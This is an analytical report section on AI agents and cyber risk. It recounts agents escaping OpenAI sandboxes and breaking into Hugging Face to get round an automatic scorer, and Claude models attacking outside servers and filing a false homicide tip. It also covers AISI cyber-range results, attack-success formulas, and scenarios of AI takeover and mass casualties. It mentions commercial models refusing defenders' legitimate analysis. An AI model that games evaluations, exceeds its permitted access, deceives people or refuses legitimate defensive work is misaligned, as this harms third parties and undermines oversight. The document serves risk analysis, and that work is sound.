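METR disagrees. It found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to cooperate, two days before the break-in. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and were worried about the automatic scorer, which they believed would reject a correct answer unless they had obtained it through the intended vulnerability. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could get round it.

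OpenAI's account is closer to METR's than it looks. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's findings, OpenAI accepts that most of the agents already had the right answer and kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. That belief was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had got its answer. These agents could have passed by submitting what they had, so the intrusion did nothing for their scores.

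METR's version is more convincing because it is based on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Its weakness is that the records were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers didn't catch the model lying about what it read, but they couldn't rule that out.

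The difference matters because agents trying to understand a system they can't see have no obvious point at which to stop, whereas a thief who wants an answer sheet can leave once he has it. These agents kept looking for more access. OpenAI found that some of them, despite starting with a narrow goal, lost sight of their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

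Forlini suggests that the agents may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Philip Torr, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said that the model wasn't malicious and was "just doing what it was optimized to do". Torr is probably right about malice, because Hugging Face noticed that whenever an agent gave the company's cloud services a destructive command, the agent asked them only to simulate the result.

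But many of the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", and weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. A small minority refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". METR found that of the 533 agents that had already been cooperating for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

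### What the case adds to the argument

The intrusion is strong evidence for two premises of the argument from human attackers, one about access and the other about skill. A sandbox is supposed to put an agent in a very different position from a human hacker's, but these agents escaped theirs and gained the access of an ordinary hacker. They also found zero-days at two companies and combined them into a working attack on a technology company that takes security seriously. The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare in 2024 spent nine days inside the network before releasing their ransomware, compared with the agents' 13 hours. This comparison makes the agents look slightly faster than they were, since the 13 hours don't include the three days they spent online before they could run code at Hugging Face. Still, without human help, they reached the position from which a skilled human intruder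 would start doing damage.

We don't know what the agents could have done from that position if they had wanted to cause harm. Hugging Face distributes models and datasets to many other organisations, much as M.E.Doc distributed updates to Ukrainian firms before NotPetya. An intruder who altered those models or datasets unnoticed might have reached many more victims. The agents never attempted the further steps this would have required, and Hugging Face's checks might have caught the changes.

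The case is much weaker evidence that agents have everything else they would need. OpenAI gave them servers, an enormous amount of computing time and thousands of potential partners, and they depended on all of this until the end. Unlike human attackers, they could keep working only as long as someone else's computers ran them. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all those METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. This is very unlikely to have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it.

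This also means that Hugging Face deserves a bit less credit for containing the attack than it first appears. The company detected the intruders with the help of its own AI tools and shut them out on 13 July, but most of the agents had already left, and the rest had held administrative access for more than a day. An attacker who wanted to lock or delete the company's data wouldn't have needed that long. Hugging Face's investigators also lost time because the commercial AI models they first used refused to analyse the attack, apparently unable to tell a defender from a hacker. The investigators switched to a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

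The ability to switch off an agent is useful only to someone who knows what the agent is doing. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but it took 12 days from their escape to connect them with the intrusion. The alert that led to the discovery was about unusual activity on one of OpenAI's own research clusters, not about Hugging Face. Agents had gone on to get administrator access to that cluster by 19 July.

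OpenAI's best defence of its products is that the agents in the test lacked the safeguards its customers' agents have. When it later repeated the test, it found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. It also thinks its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it tuned this monitoring with hindsight.

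A hundredfold reduction is large, but the number of agents that still join in depends on how many are running. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents, about seven would still have joined in, although they would have made far fewer discoveries to share. The safeguards also offer no protection when people leave them out on purpose, and OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

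### California's lawsuit

Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. After it found out, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier, by contrast, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main American law against hacking, and compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped its creator's control.

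State governments took up the matter instead. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, ignored signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details.

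OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found.

No court has ruled on any of this. The claim about missed warnings is the easiest to believe, because OpenAI has admitted that it should have acted sooner on some early signals. The figure of 80 is harder to interpret because it could include many trivial cases, such as an agent that opened a web page it shouldn't have. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. But even if an intrusion that severe was rare, a figure anywhere near 80 would mean that OpenAI had repeatedly lost control of agents, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the intrusion as the result of a "rare and unexpected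 confluence of events".

California is seeking penalties that are small for a company of OpenAI's size. At the requested $2,500 per violation from each defendant, 80 violations would cost a defendant $200,000, about half the value of METR's credits. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently. The state also wants an order to stop the practices it objects to, which could matter far more to OpenAI than the money.

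### Claude on real websites

OpenAI was right that it wasn't the only company with this problem. In September Anthropic published an assessment of the earlier incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. Each involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to work with other agents, and in some cases Claude tried to stop the exercise. So this kind of failure doesn't require a large number of agents, though having many probably makes it worse.

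Anthropic tested one possible excuse for the models' behavior, that they thought everything around them was part of a simulation. It edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed separate incidents in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to the US government, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In some cases Claude exploited flaws in outside servers or got round restrictions to reach data that was for sale. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Claude also submitted visa forms.

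In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page didn't include a description.

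Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not thought to forbid filling in forms. The tip was dated 18 July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it is sure its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

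Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip by writing a plausible sentence in a web form, which required no hacking skill. Such a tip could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. The police system marked this one as spam, and nobody investigated it.

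## Tests of AI agents on simulated networks

Real intrusions are a poor measure of an agent's skill, because nobody knows how many other attempts failed or how weak the victims' defences were. Researchers can control both in a test. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to break into one small system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave such puzzles to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, whereas no model had solved any a year earlier (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

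A puzzle tests a single skill, but an attack on a company takes dozens of steps on many computers. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) also criticised the puzzles for leaving out most of the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated organisations with their own networks, where an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. The testers score the agent by how far it gets.

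### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

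AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 2 completions to 3. These differences don't mean much, because equally good models could easily differ by three completions in ten attempts.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

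| Range | Model | Reported | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first test | spring 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later test | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 that finished |
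| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 12 completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's result is compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. Its score also excludes any unfinished runs, and its true rate would be lower if those runs would have failed. These uncertainties are small compared with the difference between the two models.

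GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over a hardened network alone in testing, but a few of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on it, alongside hundreds that ran on other models. A model that fails this test may therefore still contribute to a real intrusion.

### What a larger budget buys

AISI limits how many tokens, which are typically parts of words, a model can process in one attempt. The limit on The Last Ones was 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached that limit. AISI expects that a higher limit would have improved the model's results.

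The effect also appears in AISI's shorter tasks, where the usual limit is only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to find out what recent models can do.

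Large token budgets are no longer expensive. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A skilled human tester would charge more than that for a day's work, so money would hardly limit an attacker who had access to such a model without its safeguards.

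### Task length and the 50% problem

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model may take much more or less time than humans do.

In November 2026 METR put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software but not specifically hacking. But AISI found similar growth in hacking tasks, using a stricter standard of 80% success. In February it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and the next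 models exceeded that trend. AISI then had trouble measuring these models' horizons because they almost always succeeded at its tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

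In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam objects that such tests are much tidier than real work. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The objection is serious for research, where it is often unclear whether a result is any good, but weaker for break-ins, because an agent can usually tell whether it has got into a computer. The gap probably matters more for later steps, such as working out which documents are valuable or how to do lasting damage.

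Even on tidy tasks, an agent with a 50% success rate is much less likely to complete an attack that needs many tasks to go right. Suppose an operation consists of ten tasks that would each take a human 27 hours. The total is 270 hours, or about seven weeks of work for one person, which is far less than Russia's hackers put into attacking Ukraine's power grid. An agent that succeeded at each task half the time and could not retry would complete all ten in about one of every thousand attempts.

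### Long chains and second chances

More generally, if an attack has *n* steps and the agent has the same chance *p* of succeeding at each, independently of the others, then

chance of completing the attack = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete a chain of 10 steps only about 35% of the time, and a chain of 32 steps only about 3% of the time. On this simple model, Mythos Preview's 3 completions out of 10 on The Last Ones would require about 96% reliability at each step, and 6 out of 10 would require a little over 98%. Small gains in reliability at each step therefore greatly increase the chance of completing a long chain.

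Retries make an even larger difference. If the agent can try each step up to *r* times, a step fails only when all *r* tries fail, so

chance of completing the attack = (1 − (1 − p)ʳ)ⁿ

If an agent has a 35% chance of completing a ten-step attack with one try at each step, its chance rises to 90% with two tries per step and 99% with three. Retrying can let agents complete a long attack even though many of their attempts fail.

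Retries help only if failure is partly due to chance. An agent that doesn't know how to do a step will fail again on the third try, as GPT-5.6 Sol presumably did on Zero Energy. The formula also assumes that failing has no consequences. That was true in The Last Ones, because AISI didn't penalize the models for actions that would set off alarms.

An alarm can be added to the calculation. Let *d* be the chance that a failed try leads defenders to notice the agent and shut it out for good, and let the agent keep trying until it either succeeds or is shut out. Its chance of getting past one step is then

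p / (p + d(1 − p))

For ten steps at 90% each, the agent completes the attack with these probabilities:

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 100% | 35% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 0% | 100% |

Good range results are therefore weak evidence that an agent could succeed against an organisation whose staff respond to every alarm. But staff at many organisations don't, and recent agents have often finished stealing data before anyone could react. For victims like these, *d* is close to zero and the ranges are fairly realistic.

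An attacker who fails at one company can also try another. Someone with a 35% chance of getting into each of five companies has an 88% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. This helps a thief who will take anyone's money, but not an attacker who needs to get into one particular company.

### What the ranges leave out and what they understate

Zero Energy was closer to a defended network than The Last Ones was. Software on its computers tried to block attacks automatically, but there was no security team, and no person or AI responded to what the software found. Zorz lists other differences from a real company. The models' safeguards were off, one of Windows' built-in protections was disabled for technical reasons, and the software lacked fixes from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had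 intended. The models only had to gain administrative control of the research network, not steal or destroy anything afterwards.

Some of the differences made the test harder than a real attack. The simulated company had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines, both of which real attackers often use to get in. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which most real companies depend on, and it is hard to say whether this made the test harder or easier.

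Agents have done less well in tests with active defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that agents could get past some defences but left warning signs under pressure. Their results varied widely between runs, and they struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in. These results date from June, before the GPT-6 models, so agents may no longer struggle with long chains. The warning signs are more likely to remain, because the agents that attacked real organisations in the autumn were easy to notice. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that testers should add active defenders, because models may soon solve every range that lacks them.

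The tests may understate agents' abilities for other reasons too. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Agents may also do better together. RAND saw one model use the progress another model had made on the same system, which saved time and money.

Work on real software supports the range results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI believes both Astra models meet this definition, and AISI said its results support that view. It is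 therefore no longer convincing to argue that an agent lacks a skilled attacker's ability to break into a corporate network, though one can still argue convincingly that it lacks the ability to stay there against a competent security team.

### The simulated plant

To cause physical harm, an agent would need to attack a different kind of target, such as an industrial control system. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates such an attack, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives its length as seven steps. It has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, but it was harder for models. Mythos Preview couldn't finish it in April, and neither could GPT-5.5 in its first test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts,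 half its success rate on the corporate network.

The shorter chain clearly wasn't easier. If the steps were equally hard, finishing seven steps 30% of the time would mean about 84% reliability at each, compared with more than 98% on The Last Ones. The steps aren't equally hard, though, and a step in one range may involve much more work than a step in the other.

AISI found that in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network, before the industrial machinery became the problem. The early failures are therefore almost no evidence of whether it could have operated the plant. Models that can break into Zero Energy would probably do better on the network part.

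A test by the consultancy Booz Allen gives more direct evidence. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated industrial lab and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case they went from a foothold at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The models were unfamiliar with the systems but adapted when something blocked them. Booz Allen sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results, but the test is still a good reason to doubt that unfamiliar equipment will delay agents as long as it delayed Sandworm in Ukraine.

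Moving equipment is still much easier than wrecking it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that the few real attacks that reach machinery differ mainly in whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky described many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". At one food plant, for example, the intruder locked the operators out by changing the central controller's credentials, which takes no knowledge of how the machinery works. An agent that can learn a plant's equipment quickly would remove some of the protection that attackers' lack of knowledge provides. But Cooling Tower had no defenders, so its three completed attacks don't show what would happen at a plant where engineers noticed the fault and took over by hand.

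## Whether remote action could cause mass casualties

No human has killed thousands of people through remote access alone, so the claim that an AI agent could do so has no human precedent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) concluded that AI was not yet capable of that. It cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control unless they got much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That report came out in February, before agents escaped from OpenAI's sandboxes and GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardened network, so it is out of date on some of these abilities. But no AI has since caused deaths on any scale.

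People who expect mass casualties describe two main routes. In one, copies of an agent disable electricity, water and fuel supplies for so long that people die. In the other, an AI gets people or laboratories to make a biological weapon for it.

### Infrastructure that stays broken

Dubber and Lazar (2025) make the fullest case for the first route in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They complain that writers on AI safety are vague about how a hostile superintelligence would do its damage. In their own scenario, which doesn't require a superintelligence, a military builds an agent that plans and carries out cyberattacks with no human involved, then loses control of it.

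They focus on the military because a criminal's agent would look for money, while a military one would look for power stations and waterworks. Governments already coerce each other by threatening to cut off such services. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed the country's leaders. Rival states would then have a reason to deploy these agents before testing them properly.

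The argument also holds that such an agent would be hard to shut down. A single copy in one data centre is easy to switch off, but an agent that had spread across many networks would keep running after defenders found some of its copies. Dubber and Lazar think removing every copy could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. They admit that a model running on scattered computers would be slow, and they expect engineers to need a few years to make it practical.

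Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. They reply that networks are much more orderly than a battlefield, and that NotPetya and WannaCry did billions of dollars of damage without being able to adapt at all. The attacks of 2026 have largely settled that point in their favour. They answer a second objection, that defenders would notice such large programs moving around, by pointing to thieves who took hundreds of gigabytes from big companies before anyone noticed. That reply is less convincing, because the agent they describe would have to stay hidden for months or years, and the agents that attacked real organisations in 2026 were noisy.

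They say much less about how broken infrastructure would kill people. They put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of what they call catastrophic. But they don't estimate how long services would be out or how many people would die.

The length of an outage depends on a race between sabotage and repair. Suppose that a disabled site takes *D* days to restore, then works for *T* days on average before the agent disables it again. At any given time,

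share of sites out of service = D / (D + T)

Ukrainian crews restored power within about six hours after a cyberattack in 2015. At that repair speed, an agent trying to keep half of all substations down at any given time would have to disable each one again about six hours after every repair. If repairs took six months, it would need to succeed at each site only about once a year. A lasting outage therefore depends much more on destroying equipment than on attacking repeatedly, and no remote attacker is known to have destroyed the parts of a power grid that are slow to replace.

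Crews can also make *T* very long by taking a site off the network and running it by hand, as the Ukrainian companies did for months. Dubber and Lazar recommend this fallback, but warn that much infrastructure lacks it because of the cost or because operators trust their existing defences too much. Governments could find out how many utilities can run by hand, and for how long, by making them practise.

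A remote attack that kills thousands of people, the lower end of mass casualties, is easier to imagine than one that kills as many as a tsunami, and it could do so without destroying any machinery. The American research on hospital ransomware found roughly one extra death among Medicare patients per attack. If an attack disabled all 4,531 general hospitals in the United States at once and was equally deadly at each, about 4,500 Medicare patients would die, with a range of about 1,200 to 7,300 given the uncertainty in that research. The real toll would probably be higher, because no neighbouring hospital could take the ambulances. However, nobody has come close to hitting every hospital in a country, and hospitals don't all run the same systems.

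*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, that begins with a similar emergency. Participants advised an imaginary US president during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. RAND ran the exercise four times with different participants. Like the insurers' scenarios, it assumes that the attack has succeeded, so it can test a government's response but can't show how likely the attack is.

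### A weapon that other people make

The best-known version of the second route is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). In this scenario, a superintelligent AI gets internet access and pays or persuades people to do a small amount of physical work, including someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI. Their work leads to microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to think of something better.

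In this scenario, the AI does almost everything by reasoning. The humans only run a few errands, and the design has to work almost at once. Whether the scenario could happen therefore depends on how much an AI could work out without testing its ideas.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, also ends with a biological attack, but after a much longer series of events. An AI company and the US government come to trust a superintelligence that is secretly pursuing its own goals. It manages the building of factories that are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2030 its successor releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

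By the time the AI attacks in *AI 2027*, humans have handed it control of factories, robots and drones, so the attack isn't an example of remote access alone. In late 2027 the AI considers an open coup but decides to wait, because people could still "pull the plug". It is far better than any human at politics and research, but it still doesn't want to rely on an internet connection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, similarly explains that the AI could move against humans from 2030 because it would then have automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

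Any plan for a biological weapon has steps that even a very capable AI can't do on a server. Somebody or something has to handle the material, and it has to come from somewhere, which gives a seller or a government the chance to refuse. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND plan whose nine measures, for this reason, include disrupting access to materials as well as information. Somebody also has to test whether the product works as designed, which takes time because living things grow at their own pace.

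An AI could try to hire people to do the physical work, as North Korea and Russia do. But the people Russia recruited on Telegram often botched arson, which is much simpler than laboratory work. Professionals would be more competent, but also more likely to recognise that something was wrong with the request.

In an exercise run by NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, technical and counter-terrorism specialists considered a fictional scenario in which malicious people caused a pandemic with AI's help, and judged it plausible. Those attackers could do the physical work themselves, so the exercise was about what AI could add to a human group.

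### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic sect in Japan, had staff, money and premises, but killed far fewer people than it wanted to. On 20 March 1995, its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). The attack passes the casualty threshold for catastrophic harm if at least a few dozen of the injuries were serious. However, it was not remote, because members carried the weapon onto the trains.

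The sect's biological weapons failed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes the programme as the most extensive by any non-state group discovered so far, and found that repeated failures did not deter the sect. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team that interviewed key members, some of them on death row, about what had gone wrong. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account of the sect's difficulties in *Aum Shinrikyo*. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that when its first edition came out, Danzig stressed that this kind of work takes "a hands-on feel" that people get in a laboratory.

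The sect had money, staff and buildings and still failed, so sceptics can fairly say that an agent with no staff or buildings would find it harder. But the sect lacked expertise, which an agent might have. If its members failed because they didn't know enough, a capable AI adviser could have made them much more dangerous. If they failed because they lacked the hands-on skill that Danzig describes, advice on a screen would have helped less. Researchers can test this by comparing how beginners do on harmless laboratory tasks with and without an AI's help.

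The aftermath of the sect's attacks also shows that forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism can be wrong. Several American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited these predictions almost 25 years after the sect's attacks, and none of the predicted attacks had occurred.

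Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. A shortage of biologists therefore can't fully explain why attacks are so rare. Presumably almost nobody with the training wants to kill people. This is little evidence of how hard an attack would be for an AI that did want to, but it suggests that such an AI would struggle to find an accomplice who was both skilled and willing, and would probably have to deceive somebody.

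### Buterin's reply, that defences improve too

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, grants most of the *AI 2027* story but criticizes its ending. He objects that only one side gets "AI superpowers". By 2030 in the story, most diseases have cures and prairies are being turned into solar farms, but humans are no better protected from an epidemic than they were in 2025.

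Buterin argues that a civilisation capable of all that could also put sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters in its buildings. It might also have wearable devices that make and inject a treatment on the spot. A biological attack would still be extremely dangerous, but unlikely to annihilate humanity as cleanly as the scenario describes.

Modest defences can achieve a lot together because their effects multiply. An epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If a disease would otherwise pass from each person to six others, three independent measures that each halve transmission reduce that number to 0.75. Unlike quarantine, filters and lamps also work against a disease nobody has noticed yet, which matters if the weapon spreads silently before it kills.

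Buterin argues that defenders would use AI to secure their software against hacking, and that individuals could resist manipulation with help from an AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. He prefers defences that make everybody harder to hurt over a central authority that hunts for threats, because a powerful AI could take over the authority and use it to attack.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made the same objection more generally in that discussion. Demski argued that AIs would build all the defensive technology and the best AIs would be allied with each other, so they could fail to build whatever might stop them, or build it badly.

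The AI researcher Tom Davidson thought this would be risky for the AI, because its developers could ask human experts for the most promising defensive projects and get suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that the suspicious employees could convince enough colleagues. He also feared that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thought six months wouldn't matter much when both an AI takeover and the defences against it needed years of physical construction.

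Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's post, objected that defences don't usually arrive first in real life. He asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. That is a reasonable complaint about human foresight, but it applies more to a first disaster than to later ones.

Whether the defences would rely on the attacker depends on how many independent AIs there are. In *AI 2027* there is effectively one, and Buterin's argument is weak. His argument is much stronger if a single agent goes rogue while other companies' models are about as capable and remain under human control. Hugging Face did on a small scale what Buterin recommends when it investigated the July 2026 break-in with a model it could run itself.

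Kokotajlo conceded that slower AI progress would leave more room for defensive technology, and that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy if a friendly superintelligence existed to help. He also said that real events might look "more like a messy war than a clean bioweapon decapitation strike", though he still expected humanity to lose. But his scenario ends cleanly only if people have no time to react, and a messy war would give them time.

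### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction, because survivors could rebuild.

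They examined how an AI might use nuclear war, disease and climate change.

| Threat | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not extinction, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads | People are too numerous and dispersed |
| Disease | A plausible extinction threat | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI reached them too |
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but far stronger greenhouse gases could be | Industry would have to make hundreds of megatons without anyone stopping it |

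To cause human extinction, an attacker would have to kill nearly everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To get below 4,000 survivors, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in two million.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as an objective and to control the physical systems behind the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough to succeed. Finally, it would need to keep running without human maintenance so it could go on killing after society collapsed.

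Vermeer found two of the three threats possible in principle, so the hypothesis did worse than the article's sceptical tone suggests. He writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone, and that somebody might create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. But he says that no such extinction could happen accidentally and that each scenario would be immensely hard to carry out.

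For an agent with only remote access, the requirement to control physical systems matters most. Such an agent can't produce hundreds of megatons of gas from a server, because that would take a large part of the chemical industry.

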